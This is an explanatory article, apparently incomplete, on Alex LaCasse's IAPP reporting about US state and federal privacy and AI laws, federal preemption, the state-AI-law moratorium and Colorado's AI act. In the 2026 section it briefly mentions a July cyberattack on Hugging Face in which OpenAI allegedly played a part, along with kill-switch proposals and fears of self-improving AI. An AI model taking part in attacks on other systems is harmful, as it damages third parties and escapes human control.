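# Alex LaCasse's IAPP reporting on US state AI and privacy legislation

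## Alex LaCasse and the IAPP newsroom

Alex LaCasse is a journalist who has reported on privacy and artificial intelligence law for the newsroom of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity law. Many of the newsroom's readers have to work out which current and upcoming rules apply to their employers. In the United States, much of that news comes from the states, because many of them have passed their own laws while Congress has not passed a general privacy or AI law. Some members of Congress want a federal law that would override the state laws.

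### From local news to privacy law

Before joining the IAPP, LaCasse covered the Seacoast of Maine and New Hampshire for Seacoast Media Group, a local news company, according to the IAPP's author page *Alex LaCasse*. He also wrote for USA Today and The Christian Science Monitor, and was a New England First Amendment Fellow and a National Press Foundation Fellow.

The IAPP is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, on that same stretch of coast, and LaCasse was not the only local reporter to join it. His colleague Jennifer Bryant spent more than 12 years as a journalist and editor and also covered the Seacoast for Seacoast Media Group, according to the IAPP's page *Jennifer Bryant*. Joe Duball, now listed as news editor, was a newspaper sports journalist for six years, according to the IAPP's page *Joseph Duball*. So at least three of the IAPP's journalists learned the trade at newspapers, where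 reporters by convention report what other people think.

At the IAPP, LaCasse has worked on newsletters and written original articles for The Privacy Advisor, the IAPP's flagship publication. The newsletters are the Daily Dashboard, which the IAPP calls a clipping service, and regional digests for Europe, Canada, the Asia-Pacific and the United States. They are much weaker evidence about LaCasse than the articles are. Bryant's author page lists the same five newsletters as LaCasse's, so they are shared work, and an item in one of them does not show what LaCasse in particular chose to cover.

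LaCasse was an IAPP staff writer from at least 2022 to 2024, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post in December 2026. His author page and an IAPP staff list both give his title as staff writer, but neither is dated. The articles on the author page run from 2022 to about spring 2024. Such pages are also not always kept up to date. Duball is "News Editor" at the top of his page but "a staff writer" in the biography below, and Bryant is a staff writer on her page but associate editor on the staff list.

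### What the IAPP is, and what "policy neutral" means

The IAPP began in 2000 as an association for privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data. In 2024 it widened its mission to include AI governance and "digital responsibility". The name of its main conference reflected the change. Matthew Newman and Mike Swift of the regulatory news service MLex wrote in *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit* (2026) that "privacy" was for the first time not the only subject in the conference's title.

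The IAPP's *About* page lists more than 100,000 professionals, over 160 local chapters and members in 155 countries. The organization sells them training and conferences, and it runs the exams for the best-known certifications in the field. Certification holders work in data protection, information auditing, information security, legal compliance and risk management. This readership explains a lot about the coverage, because a compliance manager wants to know whom a bill would apply to, what it would require and when it would start, and has less use for an argument about whether it is wise.

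The IAPP calls itself "policy neutral". In practice, it does not campaign for or against bills, but it welcomes people who do at its events and on its website. For its 2026 summit in Washington, the IAPP explained the phrase as a duty to give the stage to "a broad spectrum of voices". The speakers that year included enforcement staff from the California Privacy Protection Agency, state legislators from Connecticut, Minnesota and Vermont, and in-house lawyers from Meta and OpenAI. They also included the deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that tends to want stricter rules than those companies do.

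The IAPP can be neutral on policy and still have an interest in the subject, because an association that trains people to follow privacy and AI law does better when there is plenty of it. But that interest gives it no obvious reason to prefer fifty state laws to one demanding federal law, or the reverse, so it seems a weak reason to suspect bias in its coverage of that dispute.

### Reporting, columns and guest articles

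The IAPP files opinion pieces under "News" along with everything else, so a reader has to work out what sort of article they are reading before they can tell what its writer believes.

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, the IAPP's managing director in Washington, writes most of the staff commentary on US policy in a column called "A view from DC". Much of it is analysis, sorting proposals into types and explaining how they fit together. The IAPP still prints "OPINION" above the headline, with an editor's note that the IAPP is policy neutral and publishes such pieces so that members hear a range of views.

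The label is fair, since Zweifel-Keegan does take positions. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general reached a $220 million settlement with General Motors over its handling of drivers' data. In *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy*, Zweifel-Keegan presented the case as showing why consumer privacy laws strengthen consumer protection enforcement. In *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement*, published on December 4, 2026, Zweifel-Keegan argued that the first laws on the most powerful AI models treated each model as a finished object that officials could package up and review at set points, and that this approach is showing weaknesses now that AI systems help build their successors. These positions can reasonably be attributed to Zweifel-Keegan, but attributing them to the IAPP would contradict the editor's note, and they are not evidence of what LaCasse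 thinks.

Guest opinion pieces look almost identical. *Researcher bridges privacy protection and data innovation*, an admiring profile of a specialist in de-identifying health data, has the same "OPINION" label and nearly the same note. Kris Klein, who wrote it, is a partner at the Canadian firm nNovation and the IAPP's country leader for Canada. The label separates argument from reporting, but readers need the contributor line, which gives job titles and employers, to tell employees from outsiders.

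The IAPP's contributor guidelines require outside authors to supply their job title and organization, or the article will not run. Contributors may not promote anything or use generative AI to write the piece without written consent, and the editors check the facts. The editorial director has the final say on every submission, but approval means only that an article met the IAPP's standards and does not imply agreement. The contributor's employer is more useful for judging the argument, because a law firm partner who finds a bill unworkable may well be right but may also have clients who want it to fail.

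The Privacy Advisor has published LaCasse's original reporting, but it also took practical advice from outsiders, so an article's appearance there does not establish who wrote it. Carson's *How to contribute to The Privacy Advisor*, an older set of instructions, invited "how to" pieces from privacy professionals, some of which the editors also shared in the Daily Dashboard. The IAPP publishes reference material as well, including separate trackers for state privacy laws and state AI laws. Its *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025) is a series of country articles that the technology company HCLTech co-sponsored.

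LaCasse mostly wrote news reports, which are the hardest kind of article to infer a writer's views from. If LaCasse quotes an industry lawyer as saying that a state bill will be impossible to comply with, LaCasse vouches only that the lawyer said it. A single news story therefore usually supports no stronger claim than that LaCasse reported what someone said. The choice of sources over many articles might reveal a leaning, but editors also shape stories, and a newsroom that writes for compliance staff will give a lot of room to the costs of compliance whoever the reporter is.

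Several people in the newsroom cover the same laws as LaCasse. The staff list names Jedidiah Bracy as editorial director, Duball as news editor, and LaCasse and Caitlin Andrews as staff writers. Bracy, Duball and Andrews, not LaCasse, had the bylines on IAPP articles about Colorado's AI act, California's law on advanced models and the 2025 proposal in Congress to freeze state AI laws. Attributing an IAPP article on a state AI bill to LaCasse therefore requires checking the byline, because a colleague is often more likely to have written it.

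### State law, federal law and preemption

US states can legislate on most subjects without federal permission, and a company that does business in a state must obey both state and federal law. When the two conflict, the Constitution makes valid federal law prevail. The displacement of state law by federal law is called federal preemption. Congress can state it expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer it, for instance where nobody could comply with both laws, or where federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state law.

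In the privacy debate, the reach of a preemption clause matters most. Suppose a federal law gave companies 45 days to delete a customer's data on request, and one state allowed them only 30. The state rule would survive if Congress had set a floor, because it protects the customer more, but it would be void if Congress had set a ceiling, and everyone would get 45 days. The federal health privacy rules are a floor, and some states have stricter ones. Businesses that ask for a single national privacy standard are asking for something much closer to a ceiling. Congress can also block state laws without setting a standard of its own, which is roughly what the 2025 proposal on AI would have done for ten years.

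States began passing privacy laws because Congress had regulated privacy one industry at a time. A 1996 federal law led to rules on health records, a 1998 law covered children's data online and a 1999 law covered financial data, but most retailers, apps and data brokers fell outside all three. In 2018 California passed the first comprehensive privacy law, meaning a state law that gives residents general rights over their personal data across most industries, and other states followed. California's law let residents find out what data a company held on them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

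Each new state law then made a federal one harder to pass, since a federal law would override more state laws. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), by Keely Quinlan for the news site StateScoop, recounts that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have preempted state privacy laws with some exceptions, and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have done so very broadly. Neither became law. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer at McDermott Will & Schulte, told Quinlan that some of these efforts failed for lack of support from lawmakers in California and other states who did not want to lose the laws they had. Saunders also said that members of Congress rank the economy, immigration and national security above privacy, which is probably just as important a reason.

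The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill from April 2026. At a House subcommittee hearing in June, Republicans argued that businesses need one national standard, and Democrats and privacy advocates replied that a federal law should not override stronger state protections. Zweifel-Keegan, whom Quinlan quoted as an outside expert, called the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of 2026 "vanishingly small". The difficulty seems structural, because many businesses want a federal law mainly for preemption, which gives states with strong laws their main reason to oppose one.

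Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have new comprehensive laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont has a broader one that takes effect in 2028. By Quinlan's count, five more states, including Virginia and Connecticut, have amended their existing laws. Delaware's amendments will require businesses to investigate and document the third parties that receive personal data from them.

Critics call the result a patchwork, meaning that a company must follow differing state laws all at once. The word implies that variation is a defect, but a defender of Vermont's law would say that Vermont chose to protect its residents better. The burden on companies depends on how much the laws differ. Many share a common structure, so there are fewer distinct sets of rules than states with a law.

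AI bills grew partly out of these privacy laws. The comprehensive laws in Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut already let residents opt out of profiling, the automated analysis of personal data, when a company uses it for serious decisions such as whether to grant a loan. AI bills went somewhat further by placing duties on the companies that build or use software for such decisions. Robert Rodriguez in Colorado and James Maroney in Connecticut each sponsored their state's privacy law and later a broad AI bill.

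By 2026, state legislatures were working on AI and privacy laws at the same time. Connecticut enacted new laws in both fields, Law360 reported in *State Privacy & AI Watch*, and the law firm WilmerHale covered California's AI and privacy bills together in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has also spread from privacy to AI. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit. The forum described the rules that companies face as "increasingly fragmented".

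Another group of state AI laws has much less to do with privacy. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws address catastrophic accidents and misuse, and they would apply even to a model that had never processed anyone's personal data.

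## What LaCasse has reported on US privacy and AI law

Only a small part of LaCasse's bylined work is about state law. The IAPP's author page lists nearly 120 contributions, 47 of which are editions of Global News Roundup, a weekly digest. Of the 70 or so others, only three have a US state's law or regulator in the title, while about 15 concern Congress or federal agencies. About nine are on Canada, several cover the EU's AI Act and data protection rules, and many of the rest are member profiles or news about privacy software.

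### State privacy law

The author page credits LaCasse with *Colorado attorney general details his CPA enforcement priorities at IAPP GPS22* (2022), an IAPP report on a speech that Attorney General Philip Weiser gave at the IAPP's Washington conference on April 12. The CPA is the Colorado Privacy Act, which the state passed in 2021. It lets residents opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their personal data, and requires companies to get consent before processing certain sensitive data.

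Most of the article is about how Weiser meant to enforce the act. He would be strictest with companies that broke the law willfully and lenient with those that made honest mistakes, and he wanted to talk to potential violators before taking action. Unlike other states' privacy laws at the time, Colorado's covered nonprofits. Weiser said legislators had not wanted to exempt large, well-funded nonprofits such as hospitals, and that his office would treat small nonprofits much like small businesses.

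Weiser, who was about to enforce a new state law, also called state leadership on privacy a "second-best world". He would have preferred a federal law with clear standards that state agencies could enforce, as they can under Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law on financial regulation. It is unclear from the article whether he wanted states to be able to set stricter standards than the federal ones.

LaCasse quotes only Weiser and includes no comments on the plan from companies or consumer groups. The article also has little about how Colorado's rules would fit with those of other states. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy reported that Weiser's office wanted ideas for avoiding "consumer confusion and compliance conflicts" between them, but LaCasse mentions only "multi-jurisdiction issues" at the end of a list. LaCasse also writes that the act would take effect at the beginning of 2023, which is about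 six months too early. According to the Colorado Attorney General's website, enforcement began on July 12, 2023.

In *CPPA debuts new CPRA complaint form* (July 2023), LaCasse describes a new way to report violations to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's comprehensive privacy law. The agency had received 13 complaints in about a week. LaCasse's percentages work out to ten sworn complaints and seven from California residents, too few to reveal much about what worries Californians. He also goes through the form's questions and explains that people who swear to a complaint must give their contact details and face the penalty for perjury if they lie.

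Only a special adviser and two board members from the agency appear in LaCasse's report, and nobody from outside comments on whether complaints are likely to lead to enforcement. The Greater Los Angeles New Car Dealers Association passed the IAPP's figures on to its readers, but it gave the share of sworn complaints as 54%, while LaCasse had reported 77%.

### The Delete Act article up close

*California Legislature passes Delete Act regulating data brokers* (LaCasse, 2023) covers a disputed bill on data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information, often about people who have never dealt with them. Californians could already ask brokers to delete their data, but only one company at a time. According to the bill's sponsor, state senator Josh Becker, that right also covered only data that a broker had obtained directly from the person, which left out most of what brokers hold.

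California's Delete Act ordered the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to build a system by 2026 that would let a resident send a single deletion request to all of the state's nearly 500 registered data brokers. Brokers would have to register with the agency and, after receiving a verified request, delete the person's data every 45 days. The legislature passed the bill on September 14, 2023, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it by October 10, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Ctrl-Alt-Delete* (2023). The CPPA's *Submit a consumer privacy complaint*, last updated in June 2026, lists the resulting service as the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform.

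LaCasse begins with the vote, Newsom's deadline to sign the bill and the duties it would create. He then introduces the argument in his own words, calling the bill "a major step" in giving consumers control of their data but noting that skeptics question whether it unduly burdens businesses and could expose consumers to cyber threats.

Alysa Hutnik, a partner at the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren, argues that companies are spending millions to comply with many varying privacy laws, and may have to spend millions more if later regulations show that they misread the laws. Her complaint is about the patchwork of state laws, and it would apply to almost any new one.

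LaCasse then turns to the bill's supporters. Becker says people should control who has their information, and Tom Kemp, who advised lawmakers on the draft, argues that the sale of health and location data became intolerable after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. Chris Oswald of the Association of National Advertisers predicts more fraud, because companies will be less able to verify who people are, and says small businesses and charities will struggle to find customers and donors. LaCasse ends by returning to Hutnik, who calls the bill a "sledgehammer".

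Critics get roughly 370 words in the article and supporters 290. Critics also make the first and last arguments. Ashkan Soltani, then head of the CPPA, says only that he is pleased and expects Newsom to sign, and Becker's quotation was four months old. Oswald claims that the deletion system would cost the agency about 20 times what it had budgeted. Soltani was the obvious person to ask about that, but the article includes no reply from him, and readers cannot tell whether the figure is roughly right.

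LaCasse covers conflicts of interest more thoroughly for Kemp, who supports the bill, than for Hutnik. He notes that Kemp has invested in several companies that offer data deletion, which matters because Oswald alleges that the bill enriches such companies. Oswald's job makes his own interest plain. LaCasse gives Hutnik's firm and IAPP certification but doesn't say whether the firm advises brokers or advertisers.

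The article omits the vote margins, which were 52–14 in the Assembly and 31–9 in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking Data Broker Bill Passes California Legislature* (2023). More seriously, it quotes no privacy group in support of the bill, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed it, according to MediaPost's *California Assembly Passes New Data Broker Restrictions*. The supporters LaCasse quotes are the bill's sponsor, an investor who helped draft it, and the head of the agency that would run the system. Someone from the foundation could have argued for the bill without such ties to it. The article also quotes no data broker.

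The tilt toward the critics is modest and not habitual, since the other two state articles include no critics. LaCasse probably relied on whoever spoke at an event or was ready to comment on a bill, which would favor officials at events and organized industry on bills.

### Congress and AI in 2023

In his federal reporting, LaCasse followed AI policy from voluntary guidance to proposals for licensing. The author page credits him with the IAPP's *US NIST publishes AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), on a guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released on January 26 to help organizations manage AI risks. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce liked its flexibility, because small businesses could adopt it gradually without fear of penalties. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it a good start but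 wanted much more specific guidance for uses such as screening job applicants. The article covers reactions to the framework in detail but very little of its contents, and it omits the four functions around which the institute organized it: govern, map, measure and manage.

By July, senators were discussing binding rules. The IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*, which the author page also credits to LaCasse, covers a July 25 hearing with three witnesses who took the dangers very seriously. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought human-level AI might be only a few years away and good regulation could make a "rogue" system perhaps 100 times less likely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, wanted licensing, outside testing and a "kill switch" in every model. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said regulation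 would be a "rubber stamp" unless the government could measure the risks.

LaCasse writes that all three broadly agreed on the need for a new federal agency for AI. But the article ends with Amodei saying he is "agnostic" between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones. The summary overstated their agreement, and readers can correct it only because LaCasse also quoted Amodei at length.

In *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*, LaCasse and his editor, Duball, covered the next two hearings, which took place at the same time on September 12. At one, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley promoted a plan to license companies that develop high-risk AI, set up an independent oversight body and make developers liable for harm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the plan. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned against "half measures"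 such as relying on transparency and ethical principles, and urged lawmakers to ban systems that were too dangerous.

The other hearing had four witnesses, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). Duball and LaCasse quoted only the two from trade associations, leaving out Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS. Their closing paragraph also placed Rob Strayer, one of the trade association witnesses, at the wrong hearing. The IAPP lets readers claim continuing education credit for this article, as it does for several others by LaCasse, so such slips matter a little more than they would in an ordinary news report.

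In October, a House subcommittee considered whether privacy or AI legislation should come first, as LaCasse (2023) reported in *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*. Members of both parties wanted a comprehensive privacy law along the lines of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had stalled in 2022. All the witnesses supported that bill's aims, but they differed on whether a separate AI law was also needed. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thought that the bill's protections and existing regulators' powers could provide a baseline without one. Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, believed that Congress would eventually have to pass an AI law anyway.

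Kak's sharpest disagreement was with Victoria Espinel, the head of BSA, a software industry group, over who should check AI systems. Espinel accepted that the law should require developers to assess the effects of high-risk systems, but opposed mandatory outside audits because there was no accredited body of auditors and no agreed standard for them to apply. Kak replied that companies would be "grading their own homework". She wanted them to publish the assessments before releasing a model, and did not want developers alone to choose the measures of success. LaCasse gives the two similar space and this time gives the last word to the advocate of stricter rules, which is further evidence that the order in the Delete Act article does not reflect a fixed preference.

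The author page lists one more AI hearing from that autumn, under the title "US Senate subcommittee focuses on AI in the workplace".

The House article mentions state law only when Leibowitz warns against letting states write a "patchwork" of AI laws before Congress has passed a privacy law. The NIST article and both Senate articles don't mention it. LaCasse adds in the House article that 13 states had already passed comprehensive privacy laws, and blames federal "inertia". Nobody in the article defends the states' laws, and Leibowitz faults California's for weak limits on data collection.

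### AI safety in September 2026

The available record includes no article by LaCasse on Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 53 or the AI bills in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas. The list on his author page ends in 2024, so it doesn't establish whether he wrote any, though Caitlin Andrews wrote the IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (2025).

LaCasse was still reporting for the IAPP in September 2026. His article from about September 10, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), surveyed the politics of AI safety two months before the elections. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national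 requirements. Hawley wanted answers from OpenAI about its part in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, if they won control of the chamber.

The state news is all from California, where Newsom had signed two bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, due by January 1, 2029. LaCasse also gives a date of January 1, 2028, for SB 813, but his sentence doesn't make clear whether it is the agency's deadline or a cutoff for the models, which a compliance manager would need to know. The bills partly supply the recognized body of auditors that Espinel had said was missing in 2023. LaCasse reported both her complaint and the bills but did not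 connect them.

LaCasse also returns to the kill switch that Russell had asked for in 2023. He notes that neither new law requires one, though SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have, and that Representative Ted Lieu wanted the requirement in federal law. He does not mention SB 53, the law on frontier models that California passed between the veto and the new laws, so a reader new to the subject might think the state had done nothing about these models in that time.

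Other California bills would have mattered more to the many IAPP members whose employers use AI but don't develop it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) described one of them, SB 947, in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, when it was awaiting Newsom's decision. It would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or firing someone, a ban that no other state had. LaCasse's article is about safety, so it was reasonable to leave the bill out, but the article is therefore a poor guide to what California was doing about AI overall.

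Much of the article's news also comes from other outlets, mainly Semafor, Axios and Politico, which LaCasse credits. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the senators' bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the elections. They knew about the negotiations, but they may also have wanted the bill to pass.

### Calls for a federal law

LaCasse's sources often treat a federal law as the better outcome, whether they come from a state government, like Weiser, or from Washington, like Leibowitz. In the 2026 article, LaCasse comes close to this view himself when he writes that states might address AI "in a fragmented manner" while the "drumbeat" for Congress to act grows louder. This is weak evidence of his opinion, because "fragmented" is a common word in this debate, and in the same article he calls California's new laws "landmark" and compares them to the state's earlier lead on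 privacy.

Someone can want a federal law without wanting it to override state laws, but none of these eight articles mentions preemption. The 2026 article does not address whether the senators' bill would displace the California laws it describes a few paragraphs later. The omission is most serious in the House article, where members and witnesses urge Congress to revive a bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. A month earlier, LaCasse had reported the passage of the Delete Act, which a federal law with a broad enough preemption clause could have voided.

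## State rules or one federal rule: the dispute in IAPP reporting

LaCasse's June 2025 IAPP article, *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, covered the new state law and the federal threat to it. Congress was then considering a freeze on state AI laws. Duball, Andrews and Bracy wrote most of the newsroom's other articles on the dispute.

### The moratorium and the executive order

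In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", in the text quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. Bracy, with contributions from Andrews, reported in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* that a House committee advanced it by 29 votes to 24. On May 22 the full House passed the budget bill by 215 to 214, Andrews wrote for the IAPP. That vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because the bill's tax and spending provisions got far more attention.

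The milder Senate version called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and made compliance a condition of federal broadband funding, Duball wrote in a June IAPP article. It was unclear whether a state that refused would lose access to the full $42 billion fund or only to $500 million of it. In July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill later that year but dropped the idea.

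LaCasse's Texas article came out while the Senate was still considering the moratorium. He first describes the moratorium as a limit on states' ability to draft AI legislation and later as a ban on enforcing that legislation. Only the second description matches the original House text, which would have blocked enforcement but let legislatures keep passing laws. He also doesn't mention the moratorium's link to broadband money.

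President Trump tried another route with an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, so this one directed federal agencies to look for ways to do so. The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department would identify laws to target. States with such laws could also lose some federal funding. Duball wrote both of the IAPP's main articles on the order. *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* covered a leaked draft in November, and a second article covered the signed version in December.

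Several of the specialists Duball interviewed doubted the order's legal basis. Elliot Tarloff, a former privacy official at the Federal Communications Commission, could think of no statute that would let the commission preempt state AI laws, which the order asked it to consider. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies objected that the Justice Department would be using lawsuits to create a federal standard that Congress had never passed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the order but still wanted Congress to legislate.

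### The case for each side

Many of the people defending state authority in these articles are state officials. Tom Kemp, who had advised on California's Delete Act, was running the California Privacy Protection Agency by 2025. He told the IAPP that federal law should set a high minimum standard and let states go further. He said the moratorium would instead take away existing rights and leave "nothing to fall back on". Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester, a Democrat, told the IAPP that states were picking up where the federal government had left off. State lawmakers also wrote to Congress that they could be "more nimble" in responding to AI.

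Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored the Texas law, made the argument about speed more bluntly, telling the IAPP for LaCasse's article that Congress had not managed to pass laws on "super complicated, technical things like this for a long time". Duball used the same quotation in his June article, attributing it to earlier remarks to the IAPP without naming LaCasse. So at least some of LaCasse's reporting on state AI law also appears under a colleague's byline.

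On the other side, Senator Ted Cruz defended one national approach on grounds of growth and American leadership. At the signing of Trump's order, Cruz credited the light regulation of the early internet under President Clinton with creating jobs. Representative Jay Obernolte said a moratorium would help small companies succeed. Andrews reported for the IAPP that Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee the European Union would not let member countries make their own AI rules. But the European Union has its own AI law, and the moratorium came with no general federal rules, so Heather's comparison supports a federal law better than it supports a moratorium.

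Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state law on high-risk AI on May 17, 2024, according to the National Law Review's *Will Colorado's Historic AI Law Go Live in 2026?* (2025). But a year later, his spokesman told the IAPP that Polis generally supported a moratorium, to give Congress time to create a "true 50-state solution". The disagreement did not simply follow party lines. Polis is a Democrat, while Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee opposed a moratorium until Congress had passed its own law, because her state already protected artists from AI imitations of their voices.

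### Are differing state laws unworkable?

Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told an IAPP event that the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the laws share concepts and provisions. He was more worried about AI. States had proposed over 1,000 AI bills in six months, some touching on national security, and he thought a patchwork of rules for frontier models would be "really damaging".

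Most bills fail and most of the laws that pass are narrow, so the number of bills makes the problem look larger than it is. Only 26 of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 placed broad requirements on private companies, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*. Those laws could still be a serious burden if they conflict.

Some state lawmakers had been trying to prevent that. At an IAPP conference in late 2023, Connecticut state senator James Maroney described an informal working group that met every two weeks and included about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states, the IAPP reported in an article whose writer has not been identified. Maroney hoped that "aligning definitions" would make compliance easier. The idea came from his conversations with Robert Rodriguez of Colorado while both were working on privacy bills. Many members of the group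 had no background in technology. By early 2025 it had more than 200 members, according to Bracy's *US state AI legislation in 2025*, a podcast page. The IAPP also published an open letter from the group, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, as an opinion piece titled *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024).

Colorado's SB 205 was the group's first big test. The group's discussions had informed the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The bill required both the developers of high-risk AI systems and the businesses using them to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. Businesses would also have to assess a system's likely effects, tell people when it was used in an important decision about them and let them appeal. The IAPP reported the bill's passage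 in May 2024, but it is unclear who wrote the article. Andrews covered AI for the newsroom, according to the IAPP's *Caitlin Andrews*, so she may have written it.

The act never took effect in that form. Its sponsor, Rodriguez, proposed an overhaul in April 2025, which Zweifel-Keegan covered in *A view from DC*, but the proposal failed. In Andrews's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, the lawyer David Stauss said it failed partly because developers and the businesses using their models could not agree on who should be responsible for a model after its release. Consumer and labor groups blamed technology companies, which they accused of changing their demands during the talks while lobbying Congress to block the act. In a special session that August, legislators only moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

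Legislators replaced the act in May 2026 with SB 189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains that SB 189 drops the duty of care, risk management programs and impact assessments. It keeps mostly disclosure requirements, along with rights to correct data and to have a person review an unfavorable decision. These requirements and rights apply only where automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a decision on something such as a job or a loan. The attorney general still has to define that phrase, so the law's reach is uncertain. The law also exempts many uses, including fraud prevention and marketing, according to Nelson Mullins' *Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act*.

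Federal pressure played some part. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court order followed, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Jung, a lawyer at the advocacy group TechFreedom, counts this as the federal task force's first win. Tyler Bridegan, a former Texas enforcement official, had told Duball in December that attorneys general sometimes suspend a law during a legal challenge. Westword reported that Rodriguez described the weaker bill as a response to the Trump administration's new direction. But Colorado had been trying to rewrite the act for a year before the lawsuit, so the act would probably have changed anyway.

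Colorado's experience is better evidence against demanding rules than against rules that differ between states. Businesses objected to the costs and liability, and they could have made the same objections if Colorado's had been the only AI law in the country. The Justice Department argued that the state violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial groups or the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. A national law with the same provisions would face much the same constitutional objection.

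Other states did not follow Colorado's original approach. In Virginia, a milder bill on high-risk AI passed by two votes in the Senate and four in the House, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, saying it would burden small firms and startups without large legal departments. Andrews also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which welcomed the veto because it thought the bill had too many loopholes.

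Maroney's earlier bills also failed in his own state, Connecticut. The Senate passed them, but the House did not take them up because the governor threatened a veto, according to Pluribus News. His later, narrower bill became law on May 27, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, AI in employment decisions and frontier models, and its provisions take effect in stages from October, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*.

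Texas's law forbids companies to develop or use AI for certain purposes, such as manipulating people's behavior, but Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, stressed to LaCasse that each ban requires proof of intent. Most of the other duties fall on government agencies. Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can fine them. Brown thought legislators might have scaled back the bill partly to head off the federal moratorium, though he did not expect any version to survive it. Capriglione predicted "thousands of court cases" if the moratorium passed, and LaCasse quotes nobody who supported it.

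The states did end up with different rules for AI in decisions about people, but they have been much more consistent on frontier models, where Rossen expected the most damage. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 because it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, Duball reported for the IAPP. The bill would have required safety audits and let the attorney general sue over mass harm. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million, Andrews wrote for the IAPP.

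New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* described this requirement as the first of its kind. A developer can probably comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each rule, so Rossen's fear seems overstated so far. Another state could still pass a law that conflicts with these three.

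### Would Congress fill the gap?

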